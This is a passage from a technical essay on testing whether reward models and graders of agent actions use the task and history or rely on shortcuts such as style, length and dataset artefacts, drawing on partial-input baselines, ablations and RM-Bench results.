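**Reasoning text alone.** *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) shows that an agent's reasoning can predict success. The researchers had one model attempt each customer-service task 50 times and fitted a separate classifier for each task. Using the reasoning alone, the classifiers ranked a successful run above a failed one 88.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% using the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Neither authorship nor task difficulty can explain these scores, because both runs came from the same model on the same task. However, each classifier was trained on about 33 labelled runs of its own task, so it could learn what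 success looks like on that task. A baseline trained across many tasks wouldn't have this help and would probably do worse. The reasoning result also covers only one model and one benchmark.

The closest thing to a partial-input baseline for agent graders is in *R2E-Gym* (2025), a project on coding agents. Its grader predicts whether a run produced a correct patch (the agent's final change to the code), after training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs. The researchers retrained it with parts of the input missing. They also measured how often each version picked a correct patch from 26 attempts at the same problem:

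| What the grader saw | Accuracy | Problems solved by its pick of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full run | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and run, apparently without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The patch alone determines whether the code works, so *R2E-Gym* interprets the gain from the full run as a sign that the grader relies on heuristics such as the agent's thoughts. It also reports that when the grader wrongly approved one run, the grader's attention was concentrated on passages where the agent said its fix worked. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because a run also contains test output, which is legitimate evidence about a patch. If the second row leaves out only the thoughts, most of the gain in picking patches came from the rest of the run. A grader trained on the thoughts alone would have been more informative, but *R2E-Gym* doesn't include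 one.

The easiest baseline to run uses only length and formatting, with a logistic regression on a few counts such as tokens, steps, arguments and bullet points. It has to be fitted to the actual pairs, since Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones depending on which runs are compared. A high score shows that a grader could score well on these pairs by counting, though it doesn't show that length is irrelevant to quality.

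One baseline sees only the agent's final message, which often states its answer or claims success. In one benchmark that Gill and colleagues used, an agent plays a doctor and ends with a diagnosis that the benchmark grades. They removed the final step from every run because it would have given the outcome away. Reading the final answer is legitimate for a grader that only has to judge outcomes, but it is a leak for one meant to judge the steps. This baseline can also reveal a cruder artefact. If failed runs often hit a step limit and stop without a closing message, a model can score well by checking whether there is one.

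The two actions in a pair usually follow the same task and history. A model given only the task and history must then score both actions the same, so its accuracy is 50% with ties counted as half. Higher accuracy means the setup is flawed, most likely because the order of the actions gives away the label. If the chosen action always comes first, a model that reads both together can learn to pick the first one and reach 100%. To fix this in graders that read both responses at once, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes showing each training pair in both orders.

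This guarantee does not hold when the two members of a pair come from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates gives every run of a task the same score. It gets 90% of all 100 pairings of a successful run with a failed one right, but exactly 50% within either task. At full scale, a predictor based only on how often each agent failed each task ranked 94.5% of such pairs correctly, and again 50% within a task. Both trajectories in a pair should therefore always come from the same task, or a grader can learn to recognise easy tasks instead of good runs.

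### Splitting the pairs by what the baseline gets right

The baseline can also help evaluate a grader that sees the whole input. Gururangan and colleagues labelled test items easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard if it didn't. The best of three models that read both sentences was right on 86.5% of SNLI overall, 93.4% of the easy items and 72.7% of the hard ones.

The same split works for action pairs. Suppose an action-only model picks the chosen action in 710 of 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data. A full grader is right on 667 of those 710 (94%) and on 171 of the other 290 (59%), which makes 84% overall. The table compares it with three imaginary graders:

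| Grader | The 710 pairs | The 290 pairs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the action-only model | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judges quality equally well on both groups | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| The full grader in this example | 94% | 59% | 84% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish the last two graders. The 94% is also weak evidence, since a grader would do well on those 710 pairs whether it used the task or only copied the action-only model. The two strategies give different answers on the 290 pairs, where the patterns the action-only model learned lead to the wrong action.

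The 59% is imprecise because it comes from only 290 pairs. Its standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 290), or 0.029, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take roughly 1,030 such pairs, which means about 3,600 pairs in total.

The full grader may have learned more than the action-only model did, even though 59% is only slightly better than guessing. A grader that only copied the action-only model would score 0% on these 290 pairs, and the full grader picked the other action in 171 of them. Some of those differences may be noise, because two action-only models trained with different random seeds won't make exactly the same mistakes. A second action-only model is therefore a fairer baseline than 0%. If it got 15% of the 290 pairs right, the full grader's 59% would be good evidence that it uses the task or the history.

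The 290 pairs probably also have a higher rate of wrong labels. If 40 of the 1,000 labels were wrong and 30 of those were among the 290, a perfect judge of quality would score 99% on the large group and 90% on the small one. Some pairs in the large group are also easy for a legitimate reason, for example because one action is a malformed call that any competent grader would reject. A gap between the groups therefore suggests that the grader may use a shortcut, but doesn't prove it.

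Later work on SNLI shows that part of such a gap can come from weak models. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested newer models on Gururangan and colleagues' hard items. The strongest, RoBERTa, scored 82.7% on them and 91.7% overall, a much smaller gap than in 2018. But *HypoNLI* also includes a stricter test, made up of items in which every strongly predictive phrase pointed to the wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on those and 98.9% on items where the phrases pointed to the right label, so better models still relied on the phrases.

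Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy pairs and training on the rest can create new artefacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign that the label is not contradiction. A model can also learn something real from easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed training items with strongly predictive phrases, which left 44% of the data. An older model trained on the remaining data scored 61.5% on their strict test, compared with 56.0% when trained on a random sample of the same size. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 80.9% compared with 82.8%. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artefact across labels instead. For action pairs, that would mean drawing chosen and rejected actions equally often from each source.

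### A baseline at chance does not clear the data

Even if every baseline scores 50%, the pairs may still contain an artefact, because a pattern can depend on two parts of the input at once. Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show this.

For one version, they copied every item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label's name. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading the label off the premise, which a premise-only baseline would reveal.

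The other version is harder to catch. Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

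Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. If the data contain only these nine combinations, both partial-input baselines score at chance, but a model given both words can be right every time without understanding anything.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items the classifier had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. For example, when "camera" was added to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the classifier correctly changed its answer to contradiction, apparently because many training captions that end in "camera" describe people smiling. Feng and colleagues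 regard this as an artefact, since the word looks useless to a person. It could also be weak but real evidence about the scene, so the example is less clear-cut than the code words.

Something similar could easily happen with action pairs. Suppose a developer merges two collections of 500 pairs. In one, the history lists the available tools as JSON (a structured data format), and the reference author fills in optional fields while the sampled model leaves them out. In the other, the history lists the tools in plain English, and the two habits are reversed. The action with optional fields is the chosen one in exactly half of the merged pairs, so an action-only model that relies on those fields scores 50%. A history-only model must also score 50%. A full grader can check how the history lists the tools, then check for optional fields, and get all 1,000 pairs right without using any information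 about what the user wanted. Running the action-only baseline on each collection separately would expose the problem, because it would score 100% on both.

Separate runs won't expose every artefact that depends on both the action and the history. Copying is a likely example. An expert might paste an identifier exactly as it appears in the history, while a sampled model rewrites it in an equivalent form, and the difference shows only when the action is compared with the history. In SNLI, which contains a natural artefact of this kind, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A developer can test for copying with a baseline that is given only the amount of overlap between the action and the history.

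Agents can learn such combinations too. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt instead of working out whether the task needed it. The effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. The experiment used synthetic data and studied agents, so the threshold may differ for graders.

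Developers can't list every such combination in advance, and filtering the data against the baselines they have is not enough. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Soon afterwards, BERT, which saw the full input, solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filtering can produce data just hard enough to defeat the filters, and they point to testing the trained model directly as an alternative.

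## Does a trained grader use the task and the history?

A partial-input baseline can show that a set of pairs permits a shortcut, but not that a particular grader takes it. Input ablation tests the grader itself. For action pairs, it takes four steps:

1. Score both actions with the full task and history.
2. Change one part of the input in the same way for both actions.
3. Score both again, without retraining the grader.
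4. Repeat with a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the task, to see how much the scores move anyway.

In the running example, the request is for six players and the calls are for 6 and 5. The table lists five changes to this example and what an attentive grader should do after each.

| Change to the input | What an attentive grader should do |
|---|---|
| Delete the request | Lose its preference between the calls |
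| Swap in another request, such as refunding an order | Score both calls low, with little between them |
| Change "six" to "five" in the request | Reverse its preference |
| Mask the agent's reasoning | Keep its preference, since the request and the calls settle the matter |
| Mask earlier observations | Keep its preference, unless the number of players came from something the agent had looked up |

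A grader can sometimes rank two actions correctly without seeing the user's request. A malformed call is worse than a valid one whatever the user wanted, and if the agent's reasoning repeats the request, the grader still has that information after the request is deleted.

### Rankings, raw scores and strange inputs

A large change in raw scores may have no effect on which action the grader prefers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, a study of graders that select training data, point out that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves all comparisons within that prompt unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain this constant either. The more useful quantity is the gap between the two actions:

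gap(x) = r(x, first action) − r(x, second action)

Here x is the task and history, r is the grader's score, and gap(x) is the difference in r between the two actions. If the change turns x into x′, gap(x) − gap(x′) measures how much the changed part contributed to the comparison, because any shift common to both actions' scores cancels out.

Suppose the grader scores the six-player call at 1.2 and the five-player call at 0.2. If deleting the request lowers the scores to −0.8 and −1.8, both fall by 2 but the gap is still 1, so the request played no part in the comparison. If both scores instead become 0.7, each changes by only 0.5, but the grader no longer prefers the six-player call.

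Rankings can also mislead when one cue outweighs another. In the toy case, deleting the request removes the quality cue, but the source cue already determined the ranking whenever the two cues conflicted, so no ranking changes and accuracy stays at 95%. On pairs whose members have the same source, deleting the request would cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. A developer should therefore run the ablation on pairs like those the grader will rank in use, and record the gap as well as the ranking.

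A grader's score may also change just because the input is unfamiliar. Few graders were trained on empty tasks or transcripts with missing parts, and small formatting details can affect scores a great deal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a grader's score falls when a response appears under the wrong prompt. Leaving out the marker that ends a response shrank this penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five graders that use such a marker. A carelessly formatted test could therefore make a grader that uses the task appear to ignore it. Replacing the request with a real one from another task is safer than deleting it, because each part of the input then looks normal by itself.

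### Graders of maths solutions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran ablations on four graders that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the grader picked one. The researchers then removed the question from the grader's input, or paired the solutions with a different question, and had the grader pick again. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, with 16 candidate solutions for the Skywork graders and 8 for the Llama graders:

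| Grader | One solution, no grader | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on outcomes | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion, trained on steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that graders mostly assess whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. The outcome-trained Llama grader improved on a single solution by 10.4 percentage points with the full input and by 7.4 without the question, so the question accounted for more than a quarter of the improvement. Removing the first half of every solution lowered the score as much as removing the question did (to 32.2%), and removing the second half lowered it slightly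 less (to 32.6%). The Skywork results are weaker evidence either way, because that grader improved on a single solution by only two or three points, and differences of 0.2 or 0.4 points could easily be noise.

The results with swapped questions are evidence that the graders use the question. Both Llama graders lost their entire benefit when given the wrong question, whereas a grader that ignored the question would have done equally well. A grader that uses the question should behave much like this, because every candidate is wrong for the new question and there is no good reason to prefer any of them. The smaller Skywork grader kept about half of its small benefit, which fits better with judging solutions without using the question.

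Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this changed the smaller Skywork grader's scores more than removing or swapping the question did. They treat this as a sign that the grader checks for consistency and doesn't understand the problem. But a solution that uses the wrong numbers is wrong, so a good grader's scores should change too. To grade a tool call, a grader mostly has to check details such as whether the 6 in the call matches the "six" in the request. The evidence is incomplete because they measured how far the scores moved, not whether the ranking changed.

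These graders may also have performed adequately without the question because a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers. A bare tool call doesn't restate the task, so deleting the task should lower an action grader's performance more.

### Newer graders of chat responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six chat graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters by scoring each response under its own prompt and under four prompts chosen at random. The response's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the grader, compared with 20% by chance. The wrong prompts lowered the score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. As a control, they replaced every response with the same stock reply, and the original prompt then gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time. The scores therefore depended on the match between prompt and response.

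Prompts that asked for something else on a related topic lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, a smaller penalty for five of the six graders. Noticing a mismatch is also easier than choosing between two responses that both address the prompt. Two candidate actions for the same step usually concern the same task, so a grader could pass this test and still choose between them by style. In a comparison of nine graders, the one that penalized wrong prompts most was not the one that selected the most helpful responses.

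In the same work, 17 graders' scores for the final response in a longer conversation changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations when they were given only the last user message. The graders evidently respond to earlier turns, but a change in raw scores doesn't show that those turns affect which response scores higher. Chat history also differs from an agent's history, where the decisive fact may be one line of a tool's output.

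Sensitivity to the prompt can be a fault. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), researchers used the grader Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The grader gave higher scores when the user in the prompt was white or male. That shift alone wouldn't change the ranking of responses to one prompt. But the grader also gave higher scores to responses sampled for the version of the prompt it was reading, by about 0.09 points on its own scale for race and 0.15 for gender, which can change a ranking. An ablation should therefore include changes that a good grader would ignore.

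### Why a high baseline does not convict a grader

Feng and colleagues showed that a dataset can have artifacts even if a partial-input baseline scores low on it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) showed that a high score doesn't prove that models trained on the full input ignore part of it. The paper used SNLI, where the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, and a related dataset in which a model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and one that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time. On the other dataset, the figures were 65% and 82%.

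Srikanth and Rudinger then selected 600 test items, half from each dataset, that were likely to contain artefacts because a partial-input model or a simple word-count model had labelled them correctly. One researcher rewrote each item's context so that a different label became correct, but left the sentence with the suspected artefact unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. The other researcher labelled the edited items without seeing the intended answers, and the two largely agreed.

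A model that relied only on the unchanged sentence would have repeated its old answer and been wrong on almost every edited item. Without retraining, the full-input RoBERTa models were right on 73% of the SNLI items and about 75% of the others. Word-count models given the same full input were right on only 16% and 24%, so new giveaway words introduced by the edits don't explain RoBERTa's accuracy.

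The models followed the context less well for some types of edit than for others. Accuracy was only 42% when an edit turned a neutral item into an entailment, though there were only 50 such items. Overall accuracy on the edited SNLI items was also well below the 91% on ordinary test items. The edited items may be harder, but the artefacts probably still influenced some answers. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high baseline is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model ignores its context.

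Some graders of actions may use the task less than SNLI models use the premise. The hypothesis alone left 30% of SNLI items wrong, so a model could still improve a good deal by using the premise, but a grader that can tell expert actions from sampled ones by the action alone has almost nothing left to gain from reading the task. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about chat graders and proposes splitting each score into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that also depends on the prompt.

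### Graders that barely need the picture

Graders of answers about images provide a clear case of this problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained Bradley–Terry graders on three datasets in which each pair consists of two answers to a question about a picture. They ran both an input ablation, by removing the picture from a trained grader's input, and a partial-input baseline, by training a new grader without pictures. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset:

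| Grader | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with pictures | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained with pictures, tested without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Trained and tested without pictures | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Removing the picture from a trained grader's input lowered its accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The near-perfect scores on POVID probably arose because its builders created each rejected answer by inserting invented details into a good one. Li, Wen and colleagues found that graders had learned to link bad answers to descriptive details that the question didn't call for. Length explains little of the effect in any of the datasets, because text-only graders remained accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.

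The ablation alone doesn't prove that the graders ignored the pictures when they had them, because a grader might use both the picture and the text, and rely on the text only when the picture is missing. To tell these cases apart, the researchers took pairs from the other datasets and split them by whether the text-only grader ranked them correctly. The grader trained with pictures was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only grader got wrong than on the others. Some of those pairs may simply be harder or have wrong labels, but a difference this large suggests that the grader's verdict often depended mainly on the text even when the picture was available.

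Li, Wen and colleagues also trained a grader with more weight on pairs that were difficult for the text-only grader. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who compared the graders only on the held-out pairs would have rejected the one that was more accurate on the other datasets.

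### What coding graders take from a run

For agents, the closest results are still those of *R2E-Gym*. Without a grader, a single run solved 34.4% of the problems, and at least one of 26 runs was correct for 64.4% of them. Using the patch-only grader to choose among the 26 runs added 3.2 percentage points to the single-run figure. The grader that apparently saw everything except the agent's thoughts added 7.0 points, and the grader that saw everything added 8.4.

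The researchers trained a separate grader for each input, so these figures don't show what the full grader would do if its input changed. The attention analysis in *R2E-Gym* doesn't show this either, since a grader can attend to a passage that has no effect on its verdict. A direct test would be to take failed runs that the full grader approved, delete only the sentences in which the agent says its fix worked, and check whether the grader still approves them. The same deletion in successful runs should not change the verdict, because the patch still works.

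*R2E-Gym* found that running tests is a practical way to rely less on such claims. Choosing patches by test results solved 43.7% of the problems, about as many as choosing them with the grader, and combining the two methods solved 51.0%. The tests evidently catch errors that the grader misses, although the improvement doesn't show which of those errors came from relying on the agent's account.

### A swap test for action pairs

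A developer can test directly whether the task outweighs polish by setting a polished action from another task against a plain action that fits this one. Suppose one user wants a game for six people and another wants a game for four. The plain action sets player_count to 6 and does nothing else. The polished action sets it to 4, fills in the optional fields sensibly and has the argument order of the reference author whose calls were the chosen ones in training. The test then has four steps:

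1. Confirm with a rule, by running the calls or by asking a person that each action is right for its own task and wrong for the other.
2. Score both actions under the six-player request, where the plain one should win.
3. Score the same two actions under the four-player request, where the polished one should win.
4. Count how often the grader gets both verdicts right.

Scoring the pair under both requests matters because the actions themselves don't change. A grader that looks only at the actions must prefer the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of the two verdicts right. Its accuracy is 50% however much it has learned about polish, length or authorship. The table shows what three imaginary graders would score, using the weights and error rates from the toy case and assuming that the quality cue errs independently under the two requests:

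| Grader | Plain action's task | Polished action's task | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source cue only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Source and quality cues | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Quality cue only | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The first two graders give the same verdicts, but the gaps between their scores differ. The source-only grader favours the polished action by 2.94 under both requests. The two-cue grader, when it reads both requests correctly, favours it by 1.55 (2.94 − 1.39) under the six-player request and by 4.33 (2.94 + 1.39) under the four-player one. The two-cue grader therefore uses the task, but not enough to overcome the source cue. A developer might fix it by training it on pairs with no source difference, whereas the source-only grader would have to learn to use the task from scratch.

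The other task should be similar to the one being graded. If the polished action came from an unrelated refund request, a grader could reject it on topic alone, which the chat graders in *Poolwise* already do well. Even with similar tasks, a grader might pass by counting the words an action shares with the request, so a word-overlap baseline is worth running here too.

To test whether the grader uses the history, the developer can take the polished action from an earlier step of the same run. For example, logging in a second time fits the user's request, and only the history shows that the agent has already logged in. The plain alternative would be the next useful action, such as opening the game menu. Some repeated actions are reasonable, such as logging in again after a session expires, so a person or a program must check that the repeat is useless.

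There appear to be no published results from this swap test on agent actions as of late 2026. Provided the labels are right, a failure would be strong evidence that polish affects the grader's scores more than fit does on the tested pairs. A pass would show that the grader uses the task or history well enough to reject an action meant for another situation, but the grader could still score the more polished of two actions higher when both fit.

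## Does the verdict hold when only the style changes?

A style-controlled test can detect a grader's preference for polish that a swap test misses, because it varies style independently of quality. The best-developed example, RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tests graders of chat responses. No equivalent for agent actions appears to exist as of late 2026.

### One wrong answer in three styles

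In some older benchmarks, a response's format reveals whether it was the chosen or the rejected one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports this problem in RewardBench's maths pairs, where the chosen solution often puts its final result in a typeset box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A grader can rank such pairs correctly without checking the maths.

Liu, Yao and colleagues avoided most differences of this kind by having one model, GPT-4o, write both responses in most pairs. They obtained the rejected response differently in each subject:

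- For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer. People checked that the first version was correct and the second was wrong, which left 183 questions out of 519.
- For maths and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. Reference answers settled which was which in maths, and unit tests did so in code.
- For safety, some requests only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. There the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses. Other requests are harmful, and there the chosen response refuses. The rejected responses to harmful requests come from a different, uncensored model, so in 284 of the 441 safety pairs a grader could still recognise the source.

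One of the chat questions asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. Liu, Yao and colleagues gave three short answers to a grader called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the "entanglement" sentence plus a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | 4.66 |

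The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. So the grader ranks the correct answer above the short wrong one but below the long wrong one.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with three versions of every response. The first is GPT-4o's usual output, which is detailed and uses Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. The chosen chat responses average 423 tokens with formatting, 351 without it and 40 when concise. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per question, and the accuracies on these form a 3 by 3 matrix.

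The cells in the matrix below are invented, but their averages match the real chat scores of an open-weight grader called FsfairX:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| **Chosen: detailed** | 95% | 70% | 36% |
| **Chosen: formatted** | 97% | 87% | 71% |

Three averages summarise the matrix:

- Easy accuracy is the average below the diagonal, where the chosen response has the more elaborate style. Here it is (95 + 97 + 87)/3 = 93%.
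- Normal accuracy is the average on the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. Here it is (75 + 70 + 71)/3 = 72%.
- Hard accuracy is the average above the diagonal, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style. Here it is (12 + 9 + 36)/3 = 19%.

The individual cells also show the effects of length and formatting separately. When one response is detailed and the other concise, this grader is right 95% of the time if the detailed one is correct and 12% of the time if it is wrong. When the responses differ only in formatting, the corresponding figures are 87% and 36%. Length therefore affects its verdicts more than formatting does. With 183 chat questions, each cell has a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points, so small differences between cells mean little.

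### What the matrix identifies

A large gap between easy and hard accuracy shows that the grader depends on style, and a low diagonal shows that it judges substance poorly. The toy case illustrates why both numbers matter. Suppose style replaces the source cue and has the same weight (2.94, against 1.39 for the quality cue):

| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style cue only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
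| Both cues | 100% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Quality cue only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two graders have the same gap, and only the diagonal shows that the second can detect quality. You can't use the average to tell a grader that looks only at style from one that guesses.

Some real graders from 2024 come close to these imaginary ones. One trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models, scored 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal ones and 15.5% on hard ones, so it judged little besides style. SteerLM-70B scored 48.3%, 54.9% and 54.3%, so it has almost no style gap but is hardly better than guessing.

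Hard accuracy can mislead when reported alone, because a grader can also do well on hard pairs by preferring plain, short responses. The two graders with the highest hard accuracy in 2024 scored 69.6% and 69.4% on hard pairs but only 53.6% and 57.5% on easy pairs. A developer who chose a grader by its hard accuracy would have picked one biased toward plain, short responses.

The diagonal doesn't control length perfectly either. In chat, the rejected responses are about 16% longer than the chosen ones in both detailed styles. A grader that favours longer responses therefore gets some normal pairs wrong because of style, so its normal accuracy slightly understates how well it judges substance. In maths and code, the lengths match to within about 3%.

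### Has the gap closed since 2024?

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 graders in 2024. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, but it scored 46.6% on hard pairs, slightly worse than guessing, and 28.4% on hard maths pairs. The graders' benchmark scores correlated moderately with the performance of chat models trained using those graders.

By July 2025, one grader had nearly closed the gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for a new family of graders, the best of which averaged 96.0%. The table compares four of them with the 2024 leader and with an ordinary grader that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained as a baseline. The last two columns are rough estimates of how strongly substance and style affect each grader's rankings:

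| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap (points) | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
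| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, "40M" version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 | 3.44 | 0.52 |
| Baseline, Gemma 2 9B (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The estimates assume that an elaborate style adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a correct ranking on easy pairs and subtracts the same amount on hard ones. The log-odds of accuracy a are ln(a/(1 − a)). Substance is then the log-odds of normal accuracy, and

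style = (log-odds of easy accuracy − log-odds of hard accuracy) / 2

Between the 2024 leader and the best 2025 grader, the estimate for substance more than tripled, while the estimate for style only halved. The gap therefore closed mostly because the newer grader is much better at detecting errors. Style still affects its scores, but seldom enough to outweigh an error it detects. If the errors were harder to find than those in RM-Bench, the same style preference could decide more of the rankings.

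Most graders still lag behind. Fein and colleagues note that the Skywork-V2 graders share a training pipeline and differ only in their base model, yet the Qwen3 version with 8 billion parameters still has a gap of 21.8 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's baseline has an even larger gap than the 2024 leader. They trained it on an older public set of preference pairs, so anyone who uses such data today can expect the same problem. When they retrained the grader with different weights on the pairs, hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell to 73.6% and normal accuracy to 69.1%. The retrained grader relied less on style but judged substance no better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier debiasing methods also raised hard accuracy while lowering easy accuracy.

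Newer papers don't always report the numbers needed to follow the gap. Two graders from November 2026 write out criteria before choosing a response. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 76.1% on RM-Bench for its grader, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7%. Both papers' main comparisons break the scores down by subject but not by difficulty, and leave out the Skywork-V2 graders. Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that their grader surpasses all open-source graders, but its RM-Bench score is about 20 points below the best Skywork-V2 grader's.

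A small gap on RM-Bench shows only that a grader is little affected by the styles RM-Bench tests. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention a grader that strongly preferred code without any explanation, a preference their matrix doesn't measure. Fein and colleagues found slight preferences for particular models' writing in five graders, including the Skywork-V2 grader that averages 92.8% on RM-Bench.

### Does a rewrite change only the style?

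RM-Bench relies on GPT-4o to change the style of a response without changing anything else, but summarizing a response can easily remove part of an error. One of the coding problems asks for a function that rounds halfway cases away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. Every version of the rejected response calls Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed versions also falsely state that this function rounds away from zero, so they contain two mistakes while the concise version contains only one.

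If summarizing a rejected response removes its only mistake, the response becomes correct but is still labeled wrong. Liu, Yao and colleagues describe in detail only their checks of the original responses, so some mislabeled summaries may remain. These would mostly affect easy pairs, since the rejected response is concise in two of the three easy cells and in none of the hard ones. A grader that judged only substance would then do worse on easy pairs than on hard ones, and a real preference for elaborate style would look smaller than it is.

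Rewriting can also change more than length and formatting. The formatted response is GPT-4o's original, the detailed one has been rewritten once, and the concise one twice. The chosen response has therefore been rewritten more times than the rejected one in every hard pair, and fewer times in every easy pair. If rewriting makes the text blander, and a grader gives bland text lower scores, the matrix will show a gap even if length and formatting don't affect the grader's scores.

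Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel such marks. They estimate how much a property such as length changes a grader's score by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, and they never score the original. Let w be 1 for a response that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a language model's rewrite of response y to give it the value w. For each response to a prompt x, they calculate a difference d in the grader's score r:

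- If y has the property, d = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).
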